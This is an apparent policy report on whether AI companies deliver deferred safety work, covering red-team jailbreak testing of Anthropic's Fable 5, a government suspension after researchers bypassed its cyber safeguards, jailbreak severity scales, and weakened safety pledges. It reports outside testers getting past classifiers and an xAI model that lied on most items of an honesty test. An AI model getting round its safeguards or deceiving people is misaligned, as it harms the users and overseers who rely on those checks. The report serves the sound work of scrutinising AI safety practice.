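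Passing a request that triggers the classifier to a weaker model is a sensible compromise, because the user still gets a capable assistant but without most of the new model's dangerous abilities. In a later version of the Firefox test, Mythos 5 produced a working attack in 88.4% of attempts and Opus 4.8 in 8.8%, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), its report on the model's abilities and safety tests.

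Anthropic did leave some work unfinished at launch. The safeguards blocked many harmless requests, and most biology and chemistry questions went to the weaker model because the company wasn't sure a narrower filter would be enough. It promised to reduce these false alarms later. A delay would inconvenience biologists but wouldn't expose anyone to more danger, whereas in most of the cases in this report, the people running the pilot postponed some of the protection.

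### What the testers found

The Glasswing pilot could show little about whether the safeguards would hold. The partners used the model for much the same work that Fable 5's safeguards block, and Anthropic had chosen them because it trusted them. The relevant evidence comes from people Anthropic invited to attack the safeguards.

Their aim was to find jailbreaks, ways of getting a model to do what its safeguards should prevent. Some jailbreaks work for a single task. A universal jailbreak unlocks most or all tasks in an area such as cyberattacks, which makes it much more dangerous. The system card reports these results:

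| Tester | What they attacked | Effort | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | Fable 5's final safeguards | A few hours, then about two days | Answers to single harmful questions within hours; later, some steps of longer attacks |
| Public competition | Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | About 100,000 attempts | Two jailbreaks, each for one simple task |
| Private competition | Fable 5 | 2,000 submissions | None |
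| Trajectory Labs | Mostly Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | About ten days | One serious task and several simpler ones |
| 10a Labs | Mostly Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | About 20 hours | None |
| Anthropic's automated attacker | Fable 5 | Up to 400 turns per run | 5% of short tasks |

None of them found a universal jailbreak. The automated attacker completed 57% of the same short tasks against Opus 4.8 with its ordinary safeguards, so the new safeguards were a large improvement.

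At launch, Anthropic emphasised that its outside competition had produced no universal jailbreak in over 1,000 hours. That figure is less impressive than it sounds. Anthropic estimated the hours from the number of attempts, and 100,000 attempts in 1,000 hours is about 36 seconds each. Nearly all the attempts targeted Opus 4.8, whose safeguards were similar but not identical to Fable 5's. The participants also couldn't automate their attacks as fully as a determined criminal could.

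The skill of the testers matters more than how long they spend. In April 2026 the UK institute, a government body that tests advanced models, found a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 within six hours, according to *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026) from CNAS, a security think tank in Washington. A few days of testing by the institute are therefore probably better evidence than the whole public competition.

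The institute made partial progress against Fable 5. It could not reliably get the model to complete long attacks, but was working on changes that might make this possible. It warned that these were interim results from a shortened testing period, and that the time it had needed did not measure how strong the safeguards were compared with others. The institute was still testing the model when Anthropic released it.

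The system card comes closest to a measurable standard where Anthropic writes that it expected the classifiers to withstand "several days of continuous attack" by top experts. The institute got past them sooner than that with single questions. They held against complete, long attacks for the two or three days available, but nobody yet knew whether they would hold for a week. Anthropic reasonably cared more about the long attacks because they enable large-scale abuse, but for the same reason it should have let the institute finish. Another two weeks of testing would have been a short delay compared with the nine weeks since April.

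### Offline after three days

On 12 June, Anthropic received a US export-control directive barring all foreign nationals, including those living in the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The company couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. CNAS describes the directive as the first time the government had used export-control powers to restrict an AI model.

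The government acted after learning that researchers at Amazon, a Glasswing partner, had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards. The researchers got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them.

The order also stopped the vetted partners from using Mythos 5. A flaw in Fable 5's cyber safeguards did not affect them, because their version had those safeguards lifted on purpose. For two weeks, organisations repairing important software lost one of their best tools. On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to more than 100 American companies and federal agencies (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

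### Had Anthropic met its condition?

Anthropic defended its safeguards in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, saying that nobody had found a universal jailbreak. It had warned at launch that some jailbreaks would get through, and it aimed to keep them narrow or expensive and to detect attacks quickly. It had begun keeping business customers' data for 30 days for the same reason. Anthropic added that if one narrow jailbreak were enough to recall a model, no leading developer could release anything.

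Anthropic then tested how dangerous the Amazon finding was. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that weaker models, including Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that every model tested could write the demonstration attack, even Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's weaker models. Willison (2026) quoted a critic who argued that Fable 5 had only done what defenders do every day, and that removing the ability would make it worse at fixing bugs.

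The government published little about its reasoning, which makes it harder to assess. CNAS reports that the administration described the finding as a jailbreak from a "highly credible trusted partner". CNAS also reports that researchers at several other companies had apparently bypassed the safeguards, and that the order followed when Anthropic did not immediately fix the problem and disable access. Anthropic says that the official letter gave no details of the security concern and that the government had offered only verbal evidence.

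Officials had some grounds for caution even if the Amazon finding was minor. Outsiders had taken at most three days to get something the safeguards were meant to block, and Anthropic could not prove that the same approach would never produce anything worse. Criminals could also use a powerful model to do damage that no later fix would undo. But these arguments support a brief pause for testing better than 18 days of controls, particularly controls on the vetted partners.

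Much of the dispute is about what the safeguards were supposed to block. Anthropic deliberately set the classifiers to block many requests that are probably harmless, to make it less likely that a dangerous one gets through. According to the company, Amazon's researchers got answers to some of these requests but obtained nothing dangerous. The safeguards failed if the standard is that they stop every request they were set to block, but on the published evidence they held if the standard is that an attacker gains nothing new.

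The second test is better because no known safeguard would pass the first. Researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, which issued the order, tested the safeguards from before and after the suspension. According to Anthropic, they agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. Their finding would be more convincing if CAISI had published it itself.

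On balance, the condition counts as "met before scale-up", but this rests mostly on the developer's own judgement, with the most useful outside test unfinished. On the government's view, it was "met late", by about three weeks. Either way, the public used the model with its original safeguards for only three days, whereas patients can spend years on an unconfirmed medicine.

Anthropic also had a strong commercial reason to judge the condition met. Bove noted that it was preparing to sell shares to the public, in a close race with OpenAI. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, argues that models this capable should undergo independent checks before release, instead of voluntary ones that developers control. Anthropic invited several outside groups, including the US government, to test Fable 5 before launch, but none of them could block it because nobody had agreed what result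 would do so.

### The fix and the shifting line

Before the controls ended, Anthropic trained another classifier, which blocked the technique in the Amazon report more than 99% of the time. It also blocked harmless requests more often during ordinary programming. Anthropic maintained that the technique had exposed nothing dangerous, so by its own account the classifier added little safety, but it did help get the model back online.

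The company also promised the government earlier access to new models and their safeguards, faster warnings about serious jailbreaks, and staff and computing power for joint research. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that officials had worked with Anthropic to ensure the model's "alignment" with US interests, according to Bove. Neither side appears to have published a test that the model had to pass before the controls could end.

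Two months later, Anthropic changed its restrictions again when it released a successor, Fable 5.1, on 1 September. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for that model says that any user may now look for vulnerabilities in source code, which seems to include much of what the June classifier was built to stop. The company also reported fewer false alarms than at Fable 5's launch, so it had done at least part of the work it postponed in June.

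Allowing more vulnerability research may well be right, because defenders need it and other models already offer it. But in September the model answered, as a standard feature, the same kind of request that had been grounds for suspending it in June. A condition such as "safeguards must prevent misuse" is therefore of little use without a definition of misuse.

Meanwhile Anthropic found another way to widen access to the version without cyber safeguards. In August, it announced in *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* that the model would power Claude Security, a product that scans a customer's code for flaws and suggests repairs. By September every business on the company's Enterprise plan could use the product, though without direct access to the model. Limiting what people can do with a model is an alternative to limiting who may use it, and it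 depends less on using a classifier to infer a user's intentions.

### A scale for judging jailbreaks

Both Anthropic and CNAS concluded that the industry had no agreed way to judge how serious a jailbreak is. After Fable 5 returned, Anthropic published a draft scale from 0 to 4, which it is developing with its Glasswing partners. A finding gets points for each of four things:

- how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools
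- how many kinds of attack it works for
- how little effort it takes to use
- how easily other people could discover it

If the finding gives attackers nothing they couldn't get elsewhere, the overall score is zero whatever the other answers are. The Amazon finding would score zero if Anthropic's account of it is correct. Anthropic wrote the scale after the dispute and has an interest in that result, but the rule is sensible because a jailbreak that produces widely available information does little harm.

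It works less well as a condition for release, because the score depends on what people can already do with other tools, and that changes. One of Anthropic's examples is a jailbreak that helps someone find Log4Shell, a notorious software flaw. In December 2021, when nobody else could find the flaw, such a jailbreak would have been serious. Today every scanner detects it, so the same jailbreak scores zero. If a careless company released a very powerful model with no safeguards, jailbreaks of every other company's model would score lower, and safeguards that had been too weak to permit a release would become good enough without anyone improving them.

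CNAS proposes a similar scale but would have the government apply it. CAISI and the National Security Agency would reproduce each reported jailbreak, try it on other companies' models, judge its severity, and match the response to the risk, from a simple repair to cutting off public access. CNAS's scale also distinguishes jailbreaks that work only for single questions from those that work for long, independent tasks. That distinction would have helped with the UK institute's findings on Fable 5, which were much worse for single questions.

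Either scale would have given Anthropic and the government something more precise to argue about in June, but both grade a jailbreak after someone has found it. To decide whether a model is ready for the public, a developer also needs rules for how long skilled people must search for jailbreaks, who those people should be, and which findings would stop the release. Without these rules, a company could find no serious jailbreaks just by testing less.

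### GPT-5.6 and government approval

Two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to a small group of partners before any wider release, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release*. Axios described this as the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch.

The request was formally voluntary. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) explained that an executive order from earlier in June had set up testing before release but deliberately avoided a licensing system. OpenAI had been working with officials on the release since before Anthropic's suspension, but it agreed to the limit after seeing what the government could do to a model it was unhappy with, which must have made the request harder to refuse.

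OpenAI began the preview on 26 June. The Stack cited a Bloomberg report that 20 partners had access. Quartz (2026) reported that the administration then approved a broad release and that the public began getting access on 9 July. The restricted stage lasted 13 days, compared with nine weeks between Mythos Preview and Fable 5.

It isn't clear that any safeguards were missing when the preview began. *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a finished set of protections. OpenAI trained the model to refuse prohibited requests. Classifiers check answers as the model writes them and can pause a risky one while a larger model reviews the conversation. The company also looks for patterns of misuse across each account. Before the launch, it used more than 700,000 hours of computing time, measured on a single type of chip, to search automatically for universal jailbreaks. These hours aren't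 comparable with the 1,000 hours of human effort in Anthropic's competition, and OpenAI's post doesn't give the number of jailbreaks found.

OpenAI planned to use the preview to continue testing the safeguards and to learn whether they interfered with legitimate work. The 20 partners could help with the second goal, but like the Glasswing partners, they could reveal little about misuse because the company had chosen people it trusted. Outside experts continued to attack the safeguards during the preview, but OpenAI did not say which findings would lead it to postpone the wider release.

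OpenAI's announcement gave no condition for ending the preview and said only that the company planned to make the model generally available "in the coming weeks". In practice the condition was government approval, since Lutnick reportedly wanted all the relevant agencies to have tested and approved the model. Approval came before general release, so if approval was the obligation, it counts as met before scale-up.

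Someone other than the developer therefore had a say in when GPT-5.6 was ready, which was not the case for Anthropic's Fable 5. But the public doesn't know what the agencies tested, what standard they applied, or whether OpenAI had to change anything. The agencies may have examined the model carefully, or they may mainly have wanted to avoid another public dispute. OpenAI objected to making this kind of access process permanent and asked for a "repeatable process for future model releases". Outsiders could check the next approval only if that process included publishing the criteria and results.

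## Do AI companies deliver the safety work they promise for later?

AI companies also make safety promises that fall due on a set date or with every release, such as publishing a report on each new model's safety tests. Other promises fall due once a model can do something dangerous, such as help someone make a biological weapon. Companies have usually published the reports, but sometimes weeks after the public got the model. Anthropic kept one important promise tied to a dangerous capability, but it and other companies rewrote or reinterpreted several more around the time those promises would have applied.

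### Reports that came after the models

In 2023 Google, OpenAI and other leading companies promised the White House that they would publish a report on every major public release that was more powerful than the best existing models. The reports, called model cards or system cards, were supposed to cover safety tests and important limitations. *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report* (Nolan and Kahn, 2025) describes similar promises that Google made under a G7 code in October 2023 and at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. None of the wording it quotes sets a publication date.

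| Release | Public access began | Safety report | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Deep Research | February 2025 | System card | 22 days |
| Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25 March 2025 | Short model card, then a detailed version | 22 days, then 34 |
| Google's updated Gemini 3 Deep Think | 12 February 2026 | Card for the related Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7 days |

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro as an "experimental" model, without a model card. On 2 April a spokesperson said the card was "forthcoming". The next day Tulsee Doshi, the head of product for Gemini, said that experimental releases were limited and meant for collecting feedback, and that Google would publish the card at the production launch. But TIME reports that Google had by then offered the model to all of its hundreds of millions of free users, saying it wanted to get the model "into more people's hands asap".

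Whether the card was late depends on that label. If it was due when the public got access, Google published it 22 days late, or 34 days late counting to the version with details of specific tests. If it was due at the production launch, Google was early, since in May it was still describing the final version as yet to come (Nolan, 2025, *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*). Judged by how many people could use the model, scale-up had happened by the start of April, so the outcome is "met late".

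Sixty British parliamentarians made much the same argument in an open letter that August. They asked Google to define deployment as the point when the public can use a model. Under that definition, a company could still test a model with a few hundred invited people without publishing a model card, but it couldn't avoid publishing one by calling a public release an experiment. Google replied that it was fulfilling its commitments and that its models went through rigorous checks.

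A late report doesn't necessarily mean late testing, and Google said that it had tested Gemini 2.5 Pro before release. But some of the outside testing was late. Google told TIME that it gave the model to the UK AI Security Institute only after 25 March, so the institute couldn't have warned Google about a problem before the public had the model.

OpenAI likewise said that it had tested Deep Research, its online research tool, before launching it. The report on it counts as "met late" if we measure from the launch. OpenAI decided not to publish a report for GPT-4.1, a model from the same year, saying that it was "not a frontier model". That is a defensible reading of the White House promise, which covered only models more powerful than the existing frontier, since OpenAI already had stronger models than GPT-4.1. But under that reading, a company can release a widely used model without ever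 having to publish a report on it.

The case of Deep Think, a Gemini mode for difficult problems, is harder to explain. In its safety framework, Google promises new evaluations when an update brings "a material increase in performance". Deep Think's February 2026 update scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. For *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, Gallagher asked Google whether it had published new risk evaluations. A spokesperson replied that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro, that the existing evaluations applied, and that further tests by Google had shown the update to be safe.

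The following week Google launched Gemini 3.1 Pro and published a model card for it. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that, according to Google, the model's "upgraded core intelligence" had first appeared in Deep Think the week before. That is hard to reconcile with the spokesperson's first answer. For seven days, people seem to have been using a substantially new model while Google referred them to tests of the old one.

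Google could have avoided the gap. It had published Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025) for an earlier version of the same mode. Gemini 3.1 Pro came with Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) even though it was only a preview in several of Google's developer tools, so a preview label needn't delay a report. The Deep Think documentation counts as "met late", by a week, provided the results for Gemini 3.1 Pro also hold for Deep Think.

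### Anthropic's promise to define the next level

In September 2023 Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, the first framework of its kind from an AI company. It sorted protections into AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. Models at the time needed ASL-2. A model that could substantially help someone make a biological weapon would need ASL-3, which includes stronger defences against misuse and theft. Anthropic would pause if it lacked the protections for a level, until it had them in place.

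Anthropic described ASL-4 only vaguely but promised to define it by the time the company reached ASL-3. The promise was sensible because a company can choose warning signs more objectively before it has a valuable model that might show them.

Anthropic dropped the promise on 31 March 2025 because, according to the changelog in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), dangerous abilities don't naturally come in neat levels, so defining each level's tests in advance would add unnecessary complexity. It promised instead to reconsider its whole list of thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards. The original promise would have fallen due less than two months later, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, its first model with ASL-3 protections.

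Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* accused Anthropic of abandoning the promise. A spokesperson answered that the 2023 policy was outdated. Anthropic later added that its current policy did define the abilities that would call for ASL-4. Obsolete responded that the original promise had also covered "warning sign evaluations", which test whether a model is getting close to those abilities, and that these were missing.

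Both sides were right on the facts. Anthropic had written the thresholds but not the tests, and it had removed the promise before breaking it, so the outcome is "changed". It is less clear whether Anthropic did so quietly. A marked-up copy of the policy on its website showed the deletion, but the summary of that update from Anthropic (2026) mentions only the new commitment, not the one it replaced, so most readers would not have known that anything had been removed.

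### The protections that arrived on time

Anthropic's ASL-3 protections are the best example of an AI company delivering safety work it had promised for later. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it had tightened security and had classifiers running to block help with chemical and biological weapons. It wasn't sure the model had crossed the threshold for requiring these protections, but it activated them because it could no longer rule that out. The promise to have ASL-3 protections against misuse in place counts as "met before scale-up".

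Anthropic (2026) says that the policy led it to build stronger safeguards, because staff had to treat them as a condition of launching a model. This is plausible, since the classifiers took a lot of work and people at a fast-growing company can always find something more urgent to do. But the evidence is the company's own account, and we can't know what it would have built without the policy. Other companies have since introduced similar classifiers. Anthropic takes some credit for this, though those companies may have been worried about the same weapons themselves.

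It is less clear whether Anthropic kept its promise about theft. On 14 May 2025, the same month as the launch, Anthropic narrowed the list of thieves that ASL-3 security has to stop. The list had previously excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a foreign state. The new list also excluded other sophisticated insiders and all insiders compromised by a state.

Anthropic argued that the danger at this level comes from large numbers of people using a model without safeguards, and that a jailbreak is more likely than theft to cause that. It also pointed out that few employees would be able to steal a model. These are reasonable points, but a single employee who posted a stolen model online could give it to everyone, and no company could take it back. Anthropic also narrowed the requirement just before it took effect, so the change may have been a correction or a sign that the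 company wasn't going to comply in time. This part of the promise counts as "changed".

Anthropic had previously missed a smaller requirement and then rewritten it. In October 2024 it disclosed that it had finished a round of model evaluations three days after its three-month limit, and that some tests had lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's full abilities. Three days hardly matter, and a company that reports such a small lapse is probably keeping proper records. But Anthropic responded to the missed deadline by extending the limit to six months, saying the extra days had improved the tests.

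### Why Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) describes the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. Version 3.0, from 24 February 2026, removed that commitment, which had never required Anthropic to pause.

Anthropic's main reason was competition. If it stopped to build safeguards and others carried on, the least careful developers would set the pace, and Anthropic would lose the ability to do useful safety research on the most advanced models. It had expected governments to step in as the dangers became clearer, but they had moved slowly. Some of the protections it would eventually need also seemed out of reach for one company. It cited a RAND report that concluded that security good enough to stop the most capable states is "currently not possible".

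Anthropic had also found its thresholds much harder to apply than it expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue the risk was low, but those tests couldn't show the risk was high either. It supported a long laboratory trial to find out, but the results were ambiguous, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished.

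This uncertainty was a problem because Anthropic's obligations depended on the answer. According to Gallagher, Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, described "an enormous amount of pressure" to declare that models lacked the dangerous abilities. He doesn't believe that Anthropic made unreasonable decisions under that pressure. But on 10 February, two weeks before the new version, the company ruled that Claude Opus 4.6 could not yet do the work of an entry-level AI researcher, while conceding that such rulings were getting harder and "more subjective than we would like". Under the old policy, the opposite ruling would have required Anthropic to make a detailed case that it had dealt with the risk of a model pursuing its own goals.

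Version 3.0 removed that threshold and kept only a higher one, so the obligation to make the case counts as "changed". Anthropic did publish a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6, as it had promised when it launched the previous model. That report covers some of what the case was meant to cover.

Williams and Freund show in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the commitment to pause had been weaker than many people thought. The 2023 version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions only in an extreme emergency. From October 2024, 16 months before Anthropic dropped the commitment, a footnote let it loosen them if a competitor was about to reach the same threshold without equivalent safeguards. They criticise the company for letting people believe that the promise was firmer than it was.

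They were unhappy about the change at first but came to see it more favourably, mainly because they preferred an honest policy to a promise the company wouldn't keep. They also pointed out that Anthropic kept its existing protections. Others were harsher. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, concluded that the company now has almost no meaningful commitments about releasing models, because it promises to make a good argument for safety and then decides for itself whether the argument is good.

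Anthropic would still delay a highly capable model if it had clear evidence that it was well ahead of everyone else. It would also do so if its safeguards were worse than those of its relevant competitors and it had strong evidence that all of them had contained the risk. It admits that it often won't know enough about competitors to tell whether either condition applies. These conditions will rarely require a delay in a close race, when companies have the most reason to skimp on safety.

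Competition is a good argument against an unlimited pause by a single company. It is a less convincing argument against smaller unilateral promises, such as a fixed period of outside testing before each major release, which would delay the release by weeks. Williams and Freund suggest others that would burden a company little, including board approval for models above a certain level of ability. The commitment to pause counts as "changed". Anthropic was at least open about the change, and withdrawing a promise before it falls due is better than breaking it. But anyone relying on the promise is left as unprotected as if Anthropic had broken it.

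### Goals in place of commitments

Version 3.0 introduced the Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of dated safety goals that Anthropic says are "not hard commitments". Anthropic grades its own progress on them. The early results are good. By April 2026 it had met two of the goals. Another goal, due by 1 January 2027, was to get better at finding jailbreaks than the outsiders Anthropic pays to look for them. Anthropic's *Previous goals* lists that work as completed on 6 October 2026. Anthropic was vaguer about a security research goal due on 30 September, writing on 19 October that it had "broadly achieved the substantive components".

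These goals have deadlines, but no release depends on meeting them. Anthropic met the jailbreak goal early, but even that counts as "met late" for the models people were already using. The company also chose the goals partly because they were achievable, so completing most of them would be less impressive than finishing the ASL-3 protections, which it had to do before it could launch.

Anthropic has already adjusted some of the newer promises. It had planned to update the public version of Claude's constitution, which describes how the model should behave, within 90 days of changing it internally. In July 2026 it changed this so that the 90 days start when it deploys a model trained on the changes. Like Google's "experimental" label, this delays when a duty begins. It is easier to defend, though, because a draft doesn't affect anybody if no deployed model has been trained on it.

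Version 3.0 also promised regular reports on the overall risk from Anthropic's models, and Anthropic published the first one under the new policy. It first promised to show unredacted copies to all staff with ordinary clearance. Since July it has promised to show them to at least 200 employees, with a lightly redacted version for the rest. Both promises count as "changed", and Anthropic recorded the changes publicly.

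### Thresholds at xAI and OpenAI

At the Seoul summit, companies also promised to publish safety frameworks. In February 2025 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, produced a draft that was mostly placeholders. According to Gallagher, it published a fuller version in August, six months after its own deadline. The obligation counts as "met late".

Unlike most such documents, xAI's August framework set a numerical limit. xAI would not deploy a model that lied more than half of the time on MASK, a test of honesty. A week later it released Grok Code Fast 1, which lied 71.9% of the time. xAI explained that the limit didn't apply because the model was for coding. Gallagher objects that dishonesty is, if anything, more dangerous in a model that carries out tasks by itself. The framework seems to have had no exception for coding models until xAI claimed one for this release, so the outcome is "changed".

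xAI later released Grok 4.1 Thinking, which scored 49%. If the test had 1,000 questions, chance alone could move that score by about three points in either direction, so the model's true rate might well be above the limit. A sensible rule would require a model to pass by more than the margin of error. Even so, a flawed number is more useful to outsiders than none. If xAI had promised only that its models would be "reasonably honest", nobody could have shown that Grok Code Fast 1 fell short.

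OpenAI had a similar dispute over wording. In February 2026 it released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it rated "High" for cybersecurity risk. Its framework appeared to require any model with that rating to have safeguards against misalignment, meaning a model acting against its developer's intentions. OpenAI said in the safety report that it was activating the associated safeguards, but conceded on a later page that these might not appear to meet the required standard.

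OpenAI argued that the wording was ambiguous and that it had meant the rule only for models that can also work independently for long periods. It added that it had no robust way to test for that ability, so on that reading it can't reliably tell when its own rule applies. Two outside critics, Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, found the original wording unambiguous. The obligation is "unresolved" because OpenAI released the model without settling whether it had the safeguards the framework called for.

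### Scoring the White House promises

Individual cases like these can't tell us how often companies keep their word, but two scorecards cover more companies.

The more relevant study, *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025), splits the eight White House commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company reports its safety evaluations and whether it pays outsiders who find flaws. Two researchers answered all 30 for each of the 16 companies that had signed, using only what the companies themselves had published by the end of 2024. They agreed on 76% of the answers, and the whole team settled the rest.

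The average company scored 53%. OpenAI came top with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80% and Google with 77%, while Apple, which had signed a year after the first group, got 13%. Companies did worst on protecting their models from theft. Eleven of the 16 scored zero on this, and the average was 17%. (The paper also gives 22.9%, but the scores it reports for individual companies fit the lower figure.)

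A zero means that the researchers found no adequate public evidence, so a score of 53% doesn't mean that companies broke 47% of their promises. A company might have excellent security that it prefers not to describe. Nearly every question partly measured transparency, although the companies had promised to publish information under only one of the eight commitments.

Other features of the method also raise scores. Eight of the companies made no models that generate sound or images, but received full credit on the four questions about marking such content, which added 13 percentage points to each of their totals. The researchers also gave credit for any constructive step, even when a company's other conduct conflicted with it. They had little choice, because much of the commitments' wording is extremely vague. An independent researcher had run into the same problem a year after the first companies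 signed. In Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House*, he noted that a company could arguably comply even if its rewards for finding flaws excluded many problems with its models.

The study's main weakness for judging whether safety work arrives before scale-up is that it doesn't record when companies acted. Wang and colleagues would give the same mark to a safety report published on launch day and one published a month later. We therefore can't sort the 480 answers into the five outcomes. We can say only that, for most companies, about half of the promised actions had visibly happened within roughly 15 months, and that the rest are "unresolved" as far as the public can tell.

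### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) is broader and more subjective. Seven outside experts graded nine companies from A to F in six areas, using 37 indicators and evidence up to 3 June 2026. Each expert covered the areas they knew best and decided how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averaged the grades. Anthropic came first with a C+, followed by OpenAI and Google DeepMind with a C each. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

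These grades measure how safe the experts consider a company's practices, not whether it kept its promises. A company that promised little and delivered all of it would still get a poor grade. The indicators include military work and performance on safety tests, which may be unrelated to any earlier promise. The institute can't verify what companies tell it, and it keeps each expert's grades confidential, so readers can't see how much the experts disagreed.

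The results also depend on the choice of experts. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* notes that the institute has long campaigned for strong action against catastrophic AI risks and that several of the experts share its concerns. Mistral complained that the method penalises companies that let anybody download their models, because their customers add the safety controls. A different panel might have given higher scores overall, but it would probably have found it hard to rank xAI above Anthropic.

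The Index found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or withdrawn earlier pledges to pause if their models became too dangerous, and people can check this against the companies' own documents. OpenAI's framework now lets it adjust its requirements according to what competitors do, much as Anthropic's footnote did. These pledges all count as "changed". One expert blamed Anthropic's retreat for undermining safety frameworks across the industry, but the companies face the same competition, and each could have reached the same decision without Anthropic's example.

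## Why do deferred obligations slip, and when is deferral reasonable?

Competition may explain why AI companies weakened their pledges to pause, but not why a veterans' health service or a police force postponed safety work. Some of the causes are much older than AI. In 1961, US Supreme Court justices disagreed about one of them, which is whether a regulator can still refuse a company that has already spent heavily in the hope of approval.

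### A reactor near Detroit

In January 1956 the Power Reactor Development Company (PRDC), a group of electricity companies and equipment manufacturers, applied to build a nuclear reactor on Lake Erie, about 35 miles from the centre of Detroit. It would be a fast breeder, a type that produces more nuclear fuel than it uses, and far larger than the experimental reactor that preceded it. The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which both promoted and regulated nuclear power, consulted its safety advisers, who said they had too little information to be sure the reactor could run there without endangering the public.

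According to *The PRDC Controversy*, a chapter of an official history of nuclear regulation, the AEC's staff agreed but were more optimistic that PRDC would solve the problems in time. One commissioner, Vance, admitted that the AEC would not ordinarily issue a permit at this stage, but feared that waiting would delay a very important programme. In August the AEC voted three to one to let PRDC build the reactor. The safety finding was a deferred obligation, and PRDC could not get a licence to operate the reactor until the AEC had found the final design safe.

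Three trade unions with members in the area challenged the permit and won on appeal. In *Int'l Union of Elec., Radio & Mach. Workers, Afl-Cio v. United States* (1960), the D.C. Circuit accepted that PRDC would save several years by building while research continued. But it warned that once a company had spent enormous sums on a reactor, the pressure to let it operate would be "great and may be irresistible". PRDC had estimated its costs at $44 million, and *Time* put the cost of the whole plant at $83 million.

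The U.S. Supreme Court reversed that ruling by seven votes to two in *Power Reactor Development Co. v. International Union* (1961). Justice Brennan argued for the majority that reactor technology was changing quickly, so engineers might solve a problem during construction that had seemed insoluble beforehand. PRDC was building at its own risk, and all parties accepted that the AEC could not legally consider the company's investment when deciding on the licence. Even with a licence, PRDC would have to raise the reactor's power in steps, with a public hearing at each one. The majority would not assume that the AEC would exceed its powers.

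Justice Douglas argued in dissent that the law required the safety finding before construction. He wrote that after a company has spent millions, "the momentum is on the side of the applicant", and that no agency wants to be responsible for an expensive project that turns out to be useless.

Brennan described what the AEC was allowed to consider, while Douglas predicted what its members would do. A ban on considering the investment is hard to enforce, because an official can approve a licence on borderline evidence without mentioning money. But Douglas had no evidence that this would happen. Industry had the opposite worry, and its representatives had complained to Congress in 1954 that a company might build a reactor and then be unable to use it. In 1989 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which had taken over the AEC's regulatory work, began to offer a combined licence for construction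 and operation, partly to make the process more predictable.

PRDC kept building throughout the lawsuit under a court order, according to *The PRDC in Court*, another chapter of the same history. By December 1960, six months before the Supreme Court ruled, the company had filled the main cooling system with liquid sodium.

The reactor, Fermi 1, started up in August 1963, and PRDC received a licence for high power in December 1965. In October 1966, loose zirconium plating blocked the flow of sodium while operators were raising the power, and two fuel assemblies began to melt. Radiation alarms sounded and the operators shut the reactor down. According to NRC's *Fermi*, there was no abnormal release into the environment, and the reactor restarted three years and nine months later. The AEC refused to extend its licence in August 1972 (Nave, *Fermi I Breeder Reactor*), and PRDC decided that November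 to close it permanently.

Formally, the AEC met the obligation before scale-up, because it ruled on safety before it allowed the reactor to run at power. The later history doesn't settle who was right. The AEC did eventually refuse a PRDC request, which is evidence against Douglas's view, but it did so only after an accident and a long repair. Nobody can know whether the commissioners would have licensed the same design if the plant had not yet been built.

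Deferring the finding exposed the public to no radiation, because the reactor could not run until the finding was made. In most of the other cases in this report, people were using the product while the safety work was outstanding. Douglas's worry applies more strongly to those cases, because the regulator has to think about the users as well as the investment.

### When it pays to be late

An invented example shows how much the order of safety work and scale-up matters to a firm. Suppose wide use of a product would earn the firm 2 million a month, and the outstanding safety work would cost 3 million and take four months.

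If the firm can't expand until it finishes the deferred work, every month of delay costs it 2 million in lost income, so it will hurry and would pay another million to finish a month sooner.

If the firm can expand before doing the safety work, it earns the extra income whether or not it does the work. Suppose the work costs 3 million, the fine for missing the deadline is 5 million, and there is a 20% chance that the regulator imposes it. The expected fine is then 1 million, so the firm saves 2 million on average by not doing the work. Doing the work would be cheaper only if the chance of a fine exceeded 60%, since 60% of 5 million is 3 million.

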